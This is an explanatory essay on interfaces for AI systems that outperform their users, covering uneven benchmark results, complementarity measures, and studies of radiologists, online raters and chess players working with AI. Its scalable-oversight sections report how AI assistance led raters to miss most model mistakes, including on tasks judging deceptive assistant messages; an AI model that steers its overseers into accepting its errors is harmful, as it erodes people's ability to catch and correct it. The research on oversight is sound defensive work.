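# Designing interfaces for AI systems that outperform their users in particular domains

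## Systems that are better than their users at one kind of task

An interface is everything through which a person and a computer system exchange information and control, including displays, commands, the explanations that come with an answer, and the procedure by which someone reviews that answer before acting on it. Designers have mostly been able to assume that the user understands the task better than the machine does, but for a growing number of tasks that assumption is false. Some AI systems are superhuman in a domain, meaning they perform better than the best people on a defined kind of task, though not necessarily on others. Many more are better only than the particular person using them, but the designers' assumption fails in those cases too.

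Someone who writes a letter with a spell-checker usually knows the words, so they notice when the program changes a surname into a common noun, and they change it back. Suppose instead that a system reads chest scans better than the doctor who uses it, and it marks a spot where she sees nothing. It may have found a tumour she missed or made a mistake, and the two cases look the same on the screen. With a weaker tool she could rely on her own impression, but here her impression is less reliable than the system's reading. She cannot ignore her own impression either, because the system does make mistakes and she may be the only person who can catch them.

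A pocket calculator also outperforms its owner without causing concern, but it follows a procedure that people understand completely, and it fails so rarely that checking it is not worth the effort. The AI systems discussed here learned their procedures from data. Nobody can write those procedures down in full, and the systems make errors often enough that somebody has to watch for them.

### An uneven lead

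A system's advantage over its users can vary widely between tasks, which makes it harder to design for. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is an example. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog's reading of OpenAI's launch tables, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In the same tables, Astra comes last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions from many fields. On ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, its score falls from 100% to 39% in a rebuilt version that leaves out historical vulnerabilities, which suggests that the perfect score depended partly on flaws already described in the training data.

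ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes the state of the game to the model and carries its moves back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

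Astra's score of 62.7% reflects how many actions it used, so it does not mean that Astra failed at 37.3% of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the scoring rule at the benchmark's launch. The score for each level is the number of actions a human reference player needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared and capped at 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for the level, and one that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the reference player would score roughly 63%. ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. It found that with the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level.

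The same model can score below or above people on the same games depending on the software around it, so a user who doesn't know the set-up can't know how good the system is at the task. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites independent researchers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization. That explanation seems doubtful for this particular gap, since ARC Prize describes the second harness only in terms of what the model retains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but scored poorly on these games until OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compression. Astra's score also varied with the reasoning setting, from 17.5% to 62.7% under the standard harness, and the lowest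 score did not come from the lowest setting.

A high score in one area of mathematics also does not carry over to others. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested AI systems on 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each conjecture. A system had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. No person had solved these problems, so the result does not show that Astra is worse than mathematicians, but it does show that 97.6% would be a badly misleading measure of general reliability in mathematics.

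Astra no longer leads several rankings. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race* reports Vals Index scores of 68.90% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 66.97% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.13% for Astra. The index weights tests of office and professional work by each sector's share of the American economy. Less than a month after presenting Argon, Google released a second Gemini 4 model, Carbon. It took first place on several rankings but still loses to competitors in some areas, according to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny. The top models change from month to month, but their abilities have so far remained uneven.

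### Scoring the pair

If a system is sometimes wrong and its user cannot easily tell when, the two together can do worse than the system alone. Suppose a person and a system each answer the same 100 questions, and the person gets 60 right while the system gets 90. The person then reviews the system's answers and decides whether to keep or replace each one. She replaces 10 correct answers with wrong ones and corrects 3 of the system's 10 mistakes, so together they get 90 − 10 + 3 = 83 right.

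Augmentation means that a person does better with the system than without it, so a rise from 60 to 83 is augmentation. Complementarity is a stricter standard that requires the person and system together to do better than either does alone. The pair doesn't meet it, because the system alone would have scored 90. Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, which the person did 7 times. Under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right, which she did 10 times.

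Complementarity is a much harder standard to meet than augmentation. If the person spoils *h* correct answers and repairs *r* mistakes, the pair scores 90 − *h* + *r*. Complementarity requires *r* to be larger than *h*. Augmentation only requires *h* − *r* to stay below 30, so she could spoil 29 more answers than she repaired and a study comparing her scores with and without the system would still report a benefit. With a strong enough system, almost any interface will pass the augmentation test. So when somebody claims that an AI tool helps its users, it is worth asking how the tool would have done without them.

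If she stopped overriding the system, she would score 90, and all ten of its mistakes would go through. Whether that is better than 83 depends on how serious the mistakes are, which a plain count leaves out. If the three she repaired would each have killed a patient and the ten she spoiled were trivial, 83 is the better result. An interface designer can usually do little about the 60 or the 90, but has much more influence over how many correct answers she spoils and how many mistakes she repairs.

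### From symbiosis to joint systems

The idea that designers should treat a person and a computer as one unit is much older than any system that could beat its user at mathematics. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) modelled the partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which depend on each other to survive. Licklider, a psychologist, had recorded his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He therefore proposed that the machine do the routine work, while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses, chose the criteria and judged the machine's contributions.

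Licklider did not expect the symbiosis to last forever, and he conceded that machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what it does. A study group looking at the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 years to use it, though he allowed that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also noted that some programs could already rival people "in restricted areas", among them a geometry program that worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students. His scheme runs into trouble in these areas, because once the machine performs better than the person, the person still has to judge its work but has lost the main qualification for doing so.

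*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) gives comprehension a larger place. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to, and find solutions. This definition covers more than scoring higher on a task. He also listed four means of augmentation: physical artifacts, language, methods of working, and training. A better screen improves only the first, and a user who hasn't been trained in when to doubt the system may get little from it.

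Engelbart's main example is an architect who designs a building at a large display, with a computer as his "clerk". The clerk calculates that a window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect would have had trouble calculating this himself, but he understands it at once and can move the window. The clerk is far better at calculation than he is, and this does no harm because he gets each result in terms he already uses. These results fall well inside what Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, later called the human window, the range of memory and calculation within which people can follow how a program reaches its results.

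By the 1980s companies were building programs that offered whole diagnoses and recommendations. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods examined the working arrangement such programs implied, using a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, the machine asks for data and offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it, sometimes after requesting an explanation. The person acts as an interface between the machine and the world. Woods observed that this arrangement leaves them with two jobs, gathering data for the machine and filtering out its bad answers.

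A user who filters the machine's answers is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers. Woods feared that some users would always find grounds to call the machine unreliable and reject its answers, while others would never override it because the consequences of a mistaken override were too serious. In the example of the 100 questions, always rejecting yields 60 correct answers and never overriding yields 90. Neither policy combines the user's knowledge with the machine's.

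Woods also pointed out that very little was known about how well people tell correct machine answers from incorrect ones. He suggested treating this as a signal detection problem, which separates how well a person can discriminate between good and bad answers from how much evidence she requires before rejecting one. A warning that the system may be wrong can make a user more suspicious without making her better at telling good answers from bad. She will then reject more of both, and a system that is right 90 times in 100 gives her many more good answers to reject.

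Woods instead wanted a machine that supplied evidence and criticised the user's own plan, warning of side effects and pointing out things the user had overlooked. He drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of advisers who helped computer users at universities. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the adviser asked for some facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the one the client had. In the better ones, the adviser and client shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods judged a system successful if the person and machine together performed better than either could alone, a standard also called complementarity.

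His case, however, depends on the premise that the assumption of user incompetence was "almost always unwarranted", and that person and machine each had partial, overlapping expertise. That was reasonable for the programs of 1985, but it is less obviously true of someone who asks Astra for a proof at the level of FrontierMath Tier 4. Such a user may know very well what the result is for but have nothing to add to the mathematics. A machine that criticises the user's plan is of little use to someone who could not have made one.

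A generation later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a panel of researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers would design ever more intelligent computers. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that it saw value in more research on systems that complement people on shared tasks, pass control smoothly between automated reasoning and a human, and better explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. The panel offered no method for building such systems, but it added the explanation of goals to Woods's list. This matters most for systems that act, and Woods's consultant only advised. Horvitz has also asked how such systems affect people's conception of themselves.

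### What the user is trying to do

Licklider's judge, Engelbart's architect and Woods's reluctant filter want different things from a machine, and an interface that suits one may fail another. For a doctor who has to decide on a treatment this afternoon, the score on the 100 questions, weighted by how serious each mistake is, is a fair measure of the interface. A referee checking a machine-written proof needs to find out whether it holds, but doesn't need to be able to produce it herself. If the proof is in Lean, a computer can do much of the checking for her.

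A proof that Lean accepts may leave its readers with no understanding of why the theorem is true, and a limited number of people could explain it to them. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports the financier Alexander Gerko's worry that there are already too few mathematicians to process the results AI systems produce. If 50 years of progress arrived in two, as he predicts, it is unclear who would understand it. His prediction is speculative, but the bottleneck exists even if he is wrong, because more computing power allows more machine checking without increasing human comprehension.

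A chess player who studies with a program wants to play better without it, so the goal in learning is to raise the unaided score of 60, not the joint score of 83. A person supervising a system may have no list of answers to accept or reject. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The supervisor has to decide beforehand what the system may access, and then decide during the task when to check on it and when to stop it.

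These purposes can conflict in the same display. Showing the system's answer first saves time for a doctor with a patient waiting, but it takes away a medical student's chance to practise on the same scan. Woods had already asked how people would keep the expertise they need to filter a machine's answers once they no longer practised the task themselves.

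## When a person and a better system together do best

In the example of the 100 questions, the person would have done better to leave the system's answers alone. But if she knew the answers to four of the ten questions the system got wrong, the two together could have scored 94 by using her answers on only those four. Her own score of 60 isn't enough to tell whether such a gain is possible, because that depends on how many of the system's mistakes she would have avoided and whether anyone can tell, without an answer key, when to use her answer.

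### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two cases in which it matters whose answer is used. The opportunity, Ω, is the share of questions that the person gets right and the system gets wrong. The risk, R, is the share that the person gets wrong and the system gets right. On all other questions, both are right or both are wrong.

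They measured these shares by putting 3,957 questions both to Sonnet 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, and to groups of three people, whose answer was the one that most of the three gave. The results fall into four cells:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% (Ω) |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% (R) | 22.0% |

The top row adds up to the people's accuracy, 62.5%, and the left column to the system's, 65.3%. Oracle selection is a hypothetical method that picks the correct answer whenever the person or the system gives it. It fails only in the bottom right cell, so its accuracy is the system's accuracy plus Ω, or 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

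The gain over the better of the two sources can be calculated from the same table. The system's accuracy is the share of cases that both get right plus R, and the people's is that same share plus Ω. Oracle selection is right whenever either source is, so it beats the system by Ω and the people by R. Its gain over the more accurate source is the smaller of these, which here is 12.7 points.

A real chooser doesn't know which answer is right. Suppose it takes the people's answer on a fraction *u* of the questions in Ω and a fraction *v* of the questions in R. Compared with the system alone, it gains *u*Ω and loses *v*R, so it does better only if *u*/*v* is greater than R/Ω. With these figures, R/Ω is about 1.22, so the chooser would only have to pick the people's answer at a slightly higher rate when it is right than when it is wrong.

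If people's errors and Sonnet's were independent, Ω would be about 21.7%, because people are right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet is wrong 34.7% of the time. The actual Ω is nine points lower because some questions are hard for both. Shi and colleagues also tested a second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. People's errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. On the questions held back for testing, oracle selection between people and one of the models reached 78.1% to 79.1%, compared with 74.9% between the two models. The groups of people were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. A weaker judge can therefore give a more useful second opinion than a stronger one if its errors overlap less with the first judge's.

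### An experiment in overseeing AI

The questions came from tasks that resemble checking on AI systems. Raters judged, for example, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an assistant's last message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Other questions tested reasoning, facts and cultural knowledge. Shi and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect system leaves people little to correct. The 12.7% is therefore not an estimate of how often people can correct AI systems in general.

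In total, 416 raters from the recruitment site Prolific gave 35,613 judgements. Some worked alone and others had one of two kinds of help. With Top-N, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers with a short rationale for each, in random order and without confidence scores. Seeing alternatives was meant to help raters notice when the model's top answer was wrong. With iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered each several times. Where its answers agreed, the interface filled in the result for the rater to edit, and where they didn't, it left the subtask to the rater. Gemini then combined the pieces into a final response for the rater to review.

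Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with delegation. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Top-N. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with delegation. On questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 with delegation. For Sonnet, Ω therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, and the ceiling set by oracle selection fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

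The raters' behavior suggests why. When Top-N ranked a wrong candidate first but also listed a correct one, raters who picked from the list chose the correct one only 11% of the time in the deception task and 16% in the preferred-reply task. Delegation was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on the cultural questions, so most raters only reviewed its work.

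In one case, two replies to a question about music and hormones were almost identical, except that one ended with a question about a film the user had seen. The original user had preferred that reply, and all three unassisted raters chose it. Gemini marked the mention of the film as irrelevant or invented, with 100% confidence, and all three raters who had its help chose the other reply. Nobody in the experiment could check whether the film had come up before, because they didn't have the earlier conversation.

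Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the change. They ran the three conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that raters were assigned at random. Each method also used a different model, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Still, if the raters with help had simply been less able, they would probably have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. Instead, they did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, as they would have if they had copied its answers.

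Two data-handling errors show how easily such comparisons can be skewed. Early data had more than seven unassisted raters per factual question but only about three assisted ones. Larger groups vote more accurately, so working alone looked better than it was. In the cultural task, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their formatting, but almost no answers from raters using delegation. Shi and colleagues found and corrected both errors, but they have not released the ratings, which limits what outsiders can check.

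They also tried leaving people's answers alone and using a rule, called a router, to choose between the two sources afterwards. Most of their routers used confidence, measured by the model's stated certainty, how often it repeated the same answer, or how much the three people agreed. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing, the best routing rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points *below* the better single source. They picked the best rule after seeing the test results, so this figure overstates how well routing works. With all the test questions pooled, the best routers for unassisted people and Sonnet gained 0.9 points over Sonnet alone, out of a possible 12 or so.

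The threshold of 1.22 was hard to reach because low confidence only shows that a question is difficult for the model, and the question may be just as difficult for people. Among the cultural questions that Sonnet answered inconsistently and only one side got right, people were right 33 times and Sonnet 17. Among such reasoning puzzles, Sonnet was right 17 times and people 11. Routing by confidence also misses the errors that matter most. In 39 cases involving unsafe instructions to the household robot, people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, and the router kept Sonnet's answer in every case.

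In one contrary result, groups using delegation scored 66.5% on the test questions, compared with 64.9% for Gemini alone and 64.6% for unassisted groups. This meets the definition of complementarity, but the gain over Gemini was only 1.6 points, and Sonnet alone scored 67.0%.

### The wider record

Studies usually find that combining a person with an AI brings little benefit or makes performance worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments. Effects were measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations scored 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below). Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when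 the AI was better.

Most of those experiments predate generative AI, so the result might have been out of date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis with only studies of generative systems, using AI agents to search for, screen and extract new studies. Its 420 papers contain 1,955 effects and hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

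The second figure rests on only 171 effects because the other studies never measured the AI by itself, so about nine in ten of the published comparisons cannot show whether the person added anything. The pooled averages also hide large differences between experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process, so individual entries may well be wrong. Still, the two reviews' similar results are hard to dismiss, because they came from different methods applied to different studies of different technology.

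In the newer analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on the whole of it. This is a correlation across experiments that differ in many other ways, but it makes sense, because if each side has its own part, nobody has to decide whose answer to take.

### Radiologists with a second reader

Experts might do better than online raters, especially if they know things the system doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists. Each read chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that had never been given clinical histories. Five specialists in chest radiology set the standard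 for a correct diagnosis, since many of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' readings added useful information. Access to clinical history reduced the radiologists' average distance from the specialists' verdict by 4%, but access to the AI's predictions did not significantly improve their assessments on average.

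When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to them, so they weren't ignoring the AI. They became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. More information never makes someone who uses probabilities correctly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have combined the evidence wrongly.

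Agarwal and colleagues describe the mistake with a formula for how a person revises her estimate:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (weight of the AI's evidence) + *d* × (log odds from her own reading)

The weight of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. She revises correctly when *b* and *d* both equal 1 and the weight counts only what the AI adds to what she has already seen. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The other error, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's prediction as independent of her own reading although both come from the same image.

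Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI flags the same patient, and a flag like that is normally three times as likely when disease is present as when it is absent. If she multiplies the two, she gets 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the AI was only reacting to the shadow she had already seen, she has learned nothing and should stay at 3 to 1, or 75%.

The model that fitted the data best included both errors. Automation neglect alone would only have wasted some of the AI's value, but double counting can make a radiologist perform worse than she did without the AI. Urging users to trust a good system more, to counter neglect, could therefore do harm if they still double count.

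Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should read each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. They assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction, and few to a radiologist with the AI's help. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the researchers would have assigned many more cases to the two together.

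### An experiment where the pair won

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that people and AI together did better than either alone. In a classroom, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop over many rounds. Demand could change without warning, and deliveries could arrive late or never. A standard formula suggested how much to order, and a language model could accept or change the suggestion.

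Every participant played under three arrangements. With only the formula's suggestion, they had a normalised profit score of 0.466. When they saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning but still made the final decision, they scored 0.534. The language model playing alone scored 0.482. People working with the language model did better than either the model alone or people without it, though the people without it still had the formula's help.

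In the third arrangement, the model placed the orders itself, and people could give it general guidance every four rounds. The score was 0.464, no better than the model working alone. The same people using the same system lost the whole benefit when they could no longer control individual orders.

An average like this could rise even if nobody did better than both the model and their unaided self, because weak players might copy the model while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues tested for this by comparing the distribution of scores with and without the model. Suppose 70% of players beat a certain score with the model's advice, only 30% beat it without the advice, and that score is at least as high as the model's own. Then at least 40% of people could beat that score only with the advice. Using this kind of bound, they estimated that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on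 the version of the game, did better with the model than either could alone.

The most likely reason the stock game worked is that players could see when the model had gone wrong. Baek and colleagues found that people stepped in when, for example, the model failed to account for a lost order. A player who could read the model's reasoning and see that a delivery had not come could correct that mistake without being better at forecasting in general. The game also showed the results of each round before the next decision, whereas the radiologists and raters moved on to unrelated cases. Similar ability doesn't explain the game's success, because the people and models in the oversight experiment were also about equally good. Private knowledge doesn't explain it either, since radiologists had the clinical histories and still gained nothing from the AI. No experiment has varied these features one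 at a time, so this explanation remains a guess.

### When a gain can be guaranteed

A user of a new system usually has no long record of how often it is right. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) studied what such a user can safely do. In their basic model, a person forecasts some quantity, such as the result of an experiment, and also has an AI's forecast. Both forecasts contain random errors. She can compare them as often as she likes, but finding out the true result is expensive. Her only assumption about the AI's quality is that the covariance between its forecasts and the truth (a measure of how far the two rise and fall together) is at least δ, a positive number. She wants a rule that does at least as well on average as her own forecast for any AI that meets this assumption, and better in at least one case.

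Their rule first removes from the AI's forecast everything she could have predicted from her own. She then adds a small multiple of the remainder to her forecast. This guards against the double counting that misled the radiologists. The rule always helps if her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions.

If the errors tend to go in the same direction, it helps only when

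γ < δ × (share of her forecast's variance that is noise)

where γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that she considers possible. With δ at 0.5 and a noise share of 0.4, the rule works as long as γ is below 0.2. If she becomes a better forecaster and her noise share falls to 0.1, γ has to be below 0.05. So the better she is, the less error she can share with the AI before it stops being safe to use.

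Byun and Wilder compare the result only with the person alone, so they guarantee augmentation but not complementarity. But the same algebra can be used with the roles exchanged, to decide whether to adjust an AI's forecast using a person of uncertain skill. The noise share is then the AI's. As the AI improves, the limit on shared error shrinks towards zero, and then only people whose errors are unrelated or opposite to the AI's are sure to help. In forecasting and social science data, Byun and Wilder found that people's errors were positively correlated with those of language models. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

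The restriction comes from not knowing how good the AI is. Someone who knows how both forecasts relate to the truth can use any new information in the second to improve on the first. An interface that records outcomes and shows how well the person and the AI have each done on similar cases could therefore make a gain possible where a better display of the AI's answer would not.

### Chess after the engines pulled ahead

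A person's opportunity to improve on a system shrinks quickly as the system gets better. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated to the system's. If the system is right 90% of the time, only the person is right in 6% of cases (Ω) and only the system is right in 36% (R). To match the system alone, the pair must choose the person's answer at least six times as readily when it is right as when it is wrong. If the system is right 99% of the time, Ω is 0.6% and R is 39.6%, so the ratio rises to 66, and even perfect choices would gain only 0.6 percentage points.

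Chess has been through this change. Donald Michie had suggested by 1972 that people and chess programs work as partners, when people were still far stronger. In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a chess program. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments on the internet allowed any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament in a well-known series in which grandmasters with computers also took part. Their success suggests that knowing how to use the programs mattered more than playing strength.

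The advantage may not have lasted. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major benefit in adding a person to an engine. In a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best team that included a person came third. That year Kasparov was still confident that a suitable operator with an engine could beat the best machine. One tournament can't settle the matter, since entrants may also differ in hardware and preparation.

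Correspondence chess should give people their best chance to improve on an engine's play, because players have days to think about a move and the international federation allows engines. The great majority of games between top players now end in draws, which is consistent with people having become unnecessary but doesn't prove it. If both sides already play well enough to avoid losing, a person who finds slightly better moves gets the same half point as one who adds nothing. Every entrant also has a person in charge, so the results don't show how an unattended engine with the same hardware would have done.

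The successful amateurs also used engines differently from how a radiologist uses an AI's prediction. A person working with an engine can decide which lines to examine and how long to spend on each, and leave the calculation to the machine. This is closer to dividing the task than to giving a second opinion. It can remain useful after the person's own choice of move has become worthless, although engines can also take over deciding how to divide the time.

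### Whether complementarity is the right goal

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) collects the main objections to complementarity as a standard. Complementarity lacks a settled theory of how the person and the system should combine what they know. Researchers can assess it only on past cases where they have the right answers, so it can't tell a doctor whether to accept the prediction in front of her. A person and a system that both perform very poorly can achieve it by doing slightly better together. The standard also treats a tiny improvement that takes an hour of checking the same as a large one that takes a minute. And overall performance can improve while errors increase for one group of patients.

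They reply that the measure should be kept, but that a record of complementarity should be only one piece of evidence that a particular pair, working in a particular way, is reliable enough for other people to act on its answers. Other evidence includes showing that the results hold after software updates, that the task measures what it is supposed to, and that users are competent. They also propose aiming for "efficient complementarity", which weighs the gain against the time, effort and training it requires.

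This seems right but incomplete. Agarwal and colleagues had already done something similar by putting a price on radiologists' time, so their calculation could assign a case to the AI alone even if a radiologist would have improved the answer a little. But a price on time doesn't account for some of the other reasons to involve people, such as taking responsibility for a decision, or for how years of working with the system affect their skills.

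When the person's job is to catch the system's mistakes, the pair's overall performance is the wrong measure, even if it accounts for every drawback. Scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, depends on people noticing when the AI is wrong. An interface can raise their overall accuracy by leading them to agree with a system that is usually right. Shi and colleagues therefore report people's accuracy separately for the questions the system gets wrong. Groups using delegation were two points more accurate overall than groups without help, but they caught only 21.8% of Gemini's mistakes, compared with 36.2% for groups without help. The two-point gain would therefore be a poor reason to choose delegation for oversight.

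## How advice is shown and how people respond to it

Suppose an AI system has classified a spot on a chest scan as a probable tumour. The interface designer must decide whether the doctor records her own reading first, when the system's diagnosis appears, whether it comes with a confidence figure, whether other possible diagnoses appear beside it, and what explanation accompanies it. Each of these choices can change the doctor's decision even if the system's diagnosis stays the same. Researchers have varied all of them in experiments, mostly using tasks that are easier to set up than radiology.

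The main worry about how people respond to automated advice has been automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. In an aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Asking users how they would respond to bad advice therefore cannot replace observing how they actually respond.

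Agreement with a system doesn't prove reliance on it. If the doctor and the system both report a tumour, she may have followed its reading or seen the spot herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves such cases out and sorts the rest by the answer the person gave before seeing the advice:

| | Keeps the first answer | Switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right, advice wrong** | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
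| **First answer wrong, advice right** | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) also compares people's confidence before and after they see the advice, which can show that it influenced them even when they kept their answer. Both methods require people to answer before seeing the advice, and doing so may change how they treat it.

### Answering first

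People who see someone else's answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it with automation bias among the reasons human oversight of AI fails. The obvious remedy is to make users commit to an answer before they see the system's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this remedy and two others in *To Trust or to Think*. They called all three cognitive forcing functions, a medical term for interruptions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, that make people think as they decide. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient to remove to cut carbohydrates, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it proposed replacing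 an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

Some participants saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. The others made a first choice before seeing it, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it. The results for the choice of ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Advice with forcing |
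|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Right, meals the AI got wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Followed the AI's wrong suggestion** | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected, but people who never saw the AI's advice still did far better on those meals. Forcing also didn't improve accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of them, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five points on the meals where the AI was right. It made people rely less on the AI without making them much better at judging when its advice was wrong.

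People can also anchor on their own first answer. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play a city manager who makes a forecast, receives numerical advice and then makes a final forecast. When two AI sources gave advice, participants left roughly a third of the weight on their own first number. Someone who started at 100 and heard 130 from both sources would typically have finished near 120. That much weight is sensible for a good forecaster but too much for one who is much worse than the systems. Committing to an answer first reduces the influence of good advice as much as that of bad advice.

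### Making people wait or ask

Buçinca and colleagues expected a delay to work even without a recorded first answer. They reasoned that people avoid mental effort when they can, and accepting a suggestion takes less effort than evaluating one, but someone who has to wait 30 seconds has little else to do but form a view. The button was based on the idea that unrequested advice can provoke resistance, whereas people who ask for advice may pay attention to it. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether a recorded answer matters or a pause is enough.

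If people have to press a button to get advice, some won't. When Liu and Sinchaisri required an extra step to get advice from a personal AI, some participants never sought it and others tried but failed to get it. A doctor who has to request the system's reading may skip it on scans she wrongly thinks are easy.

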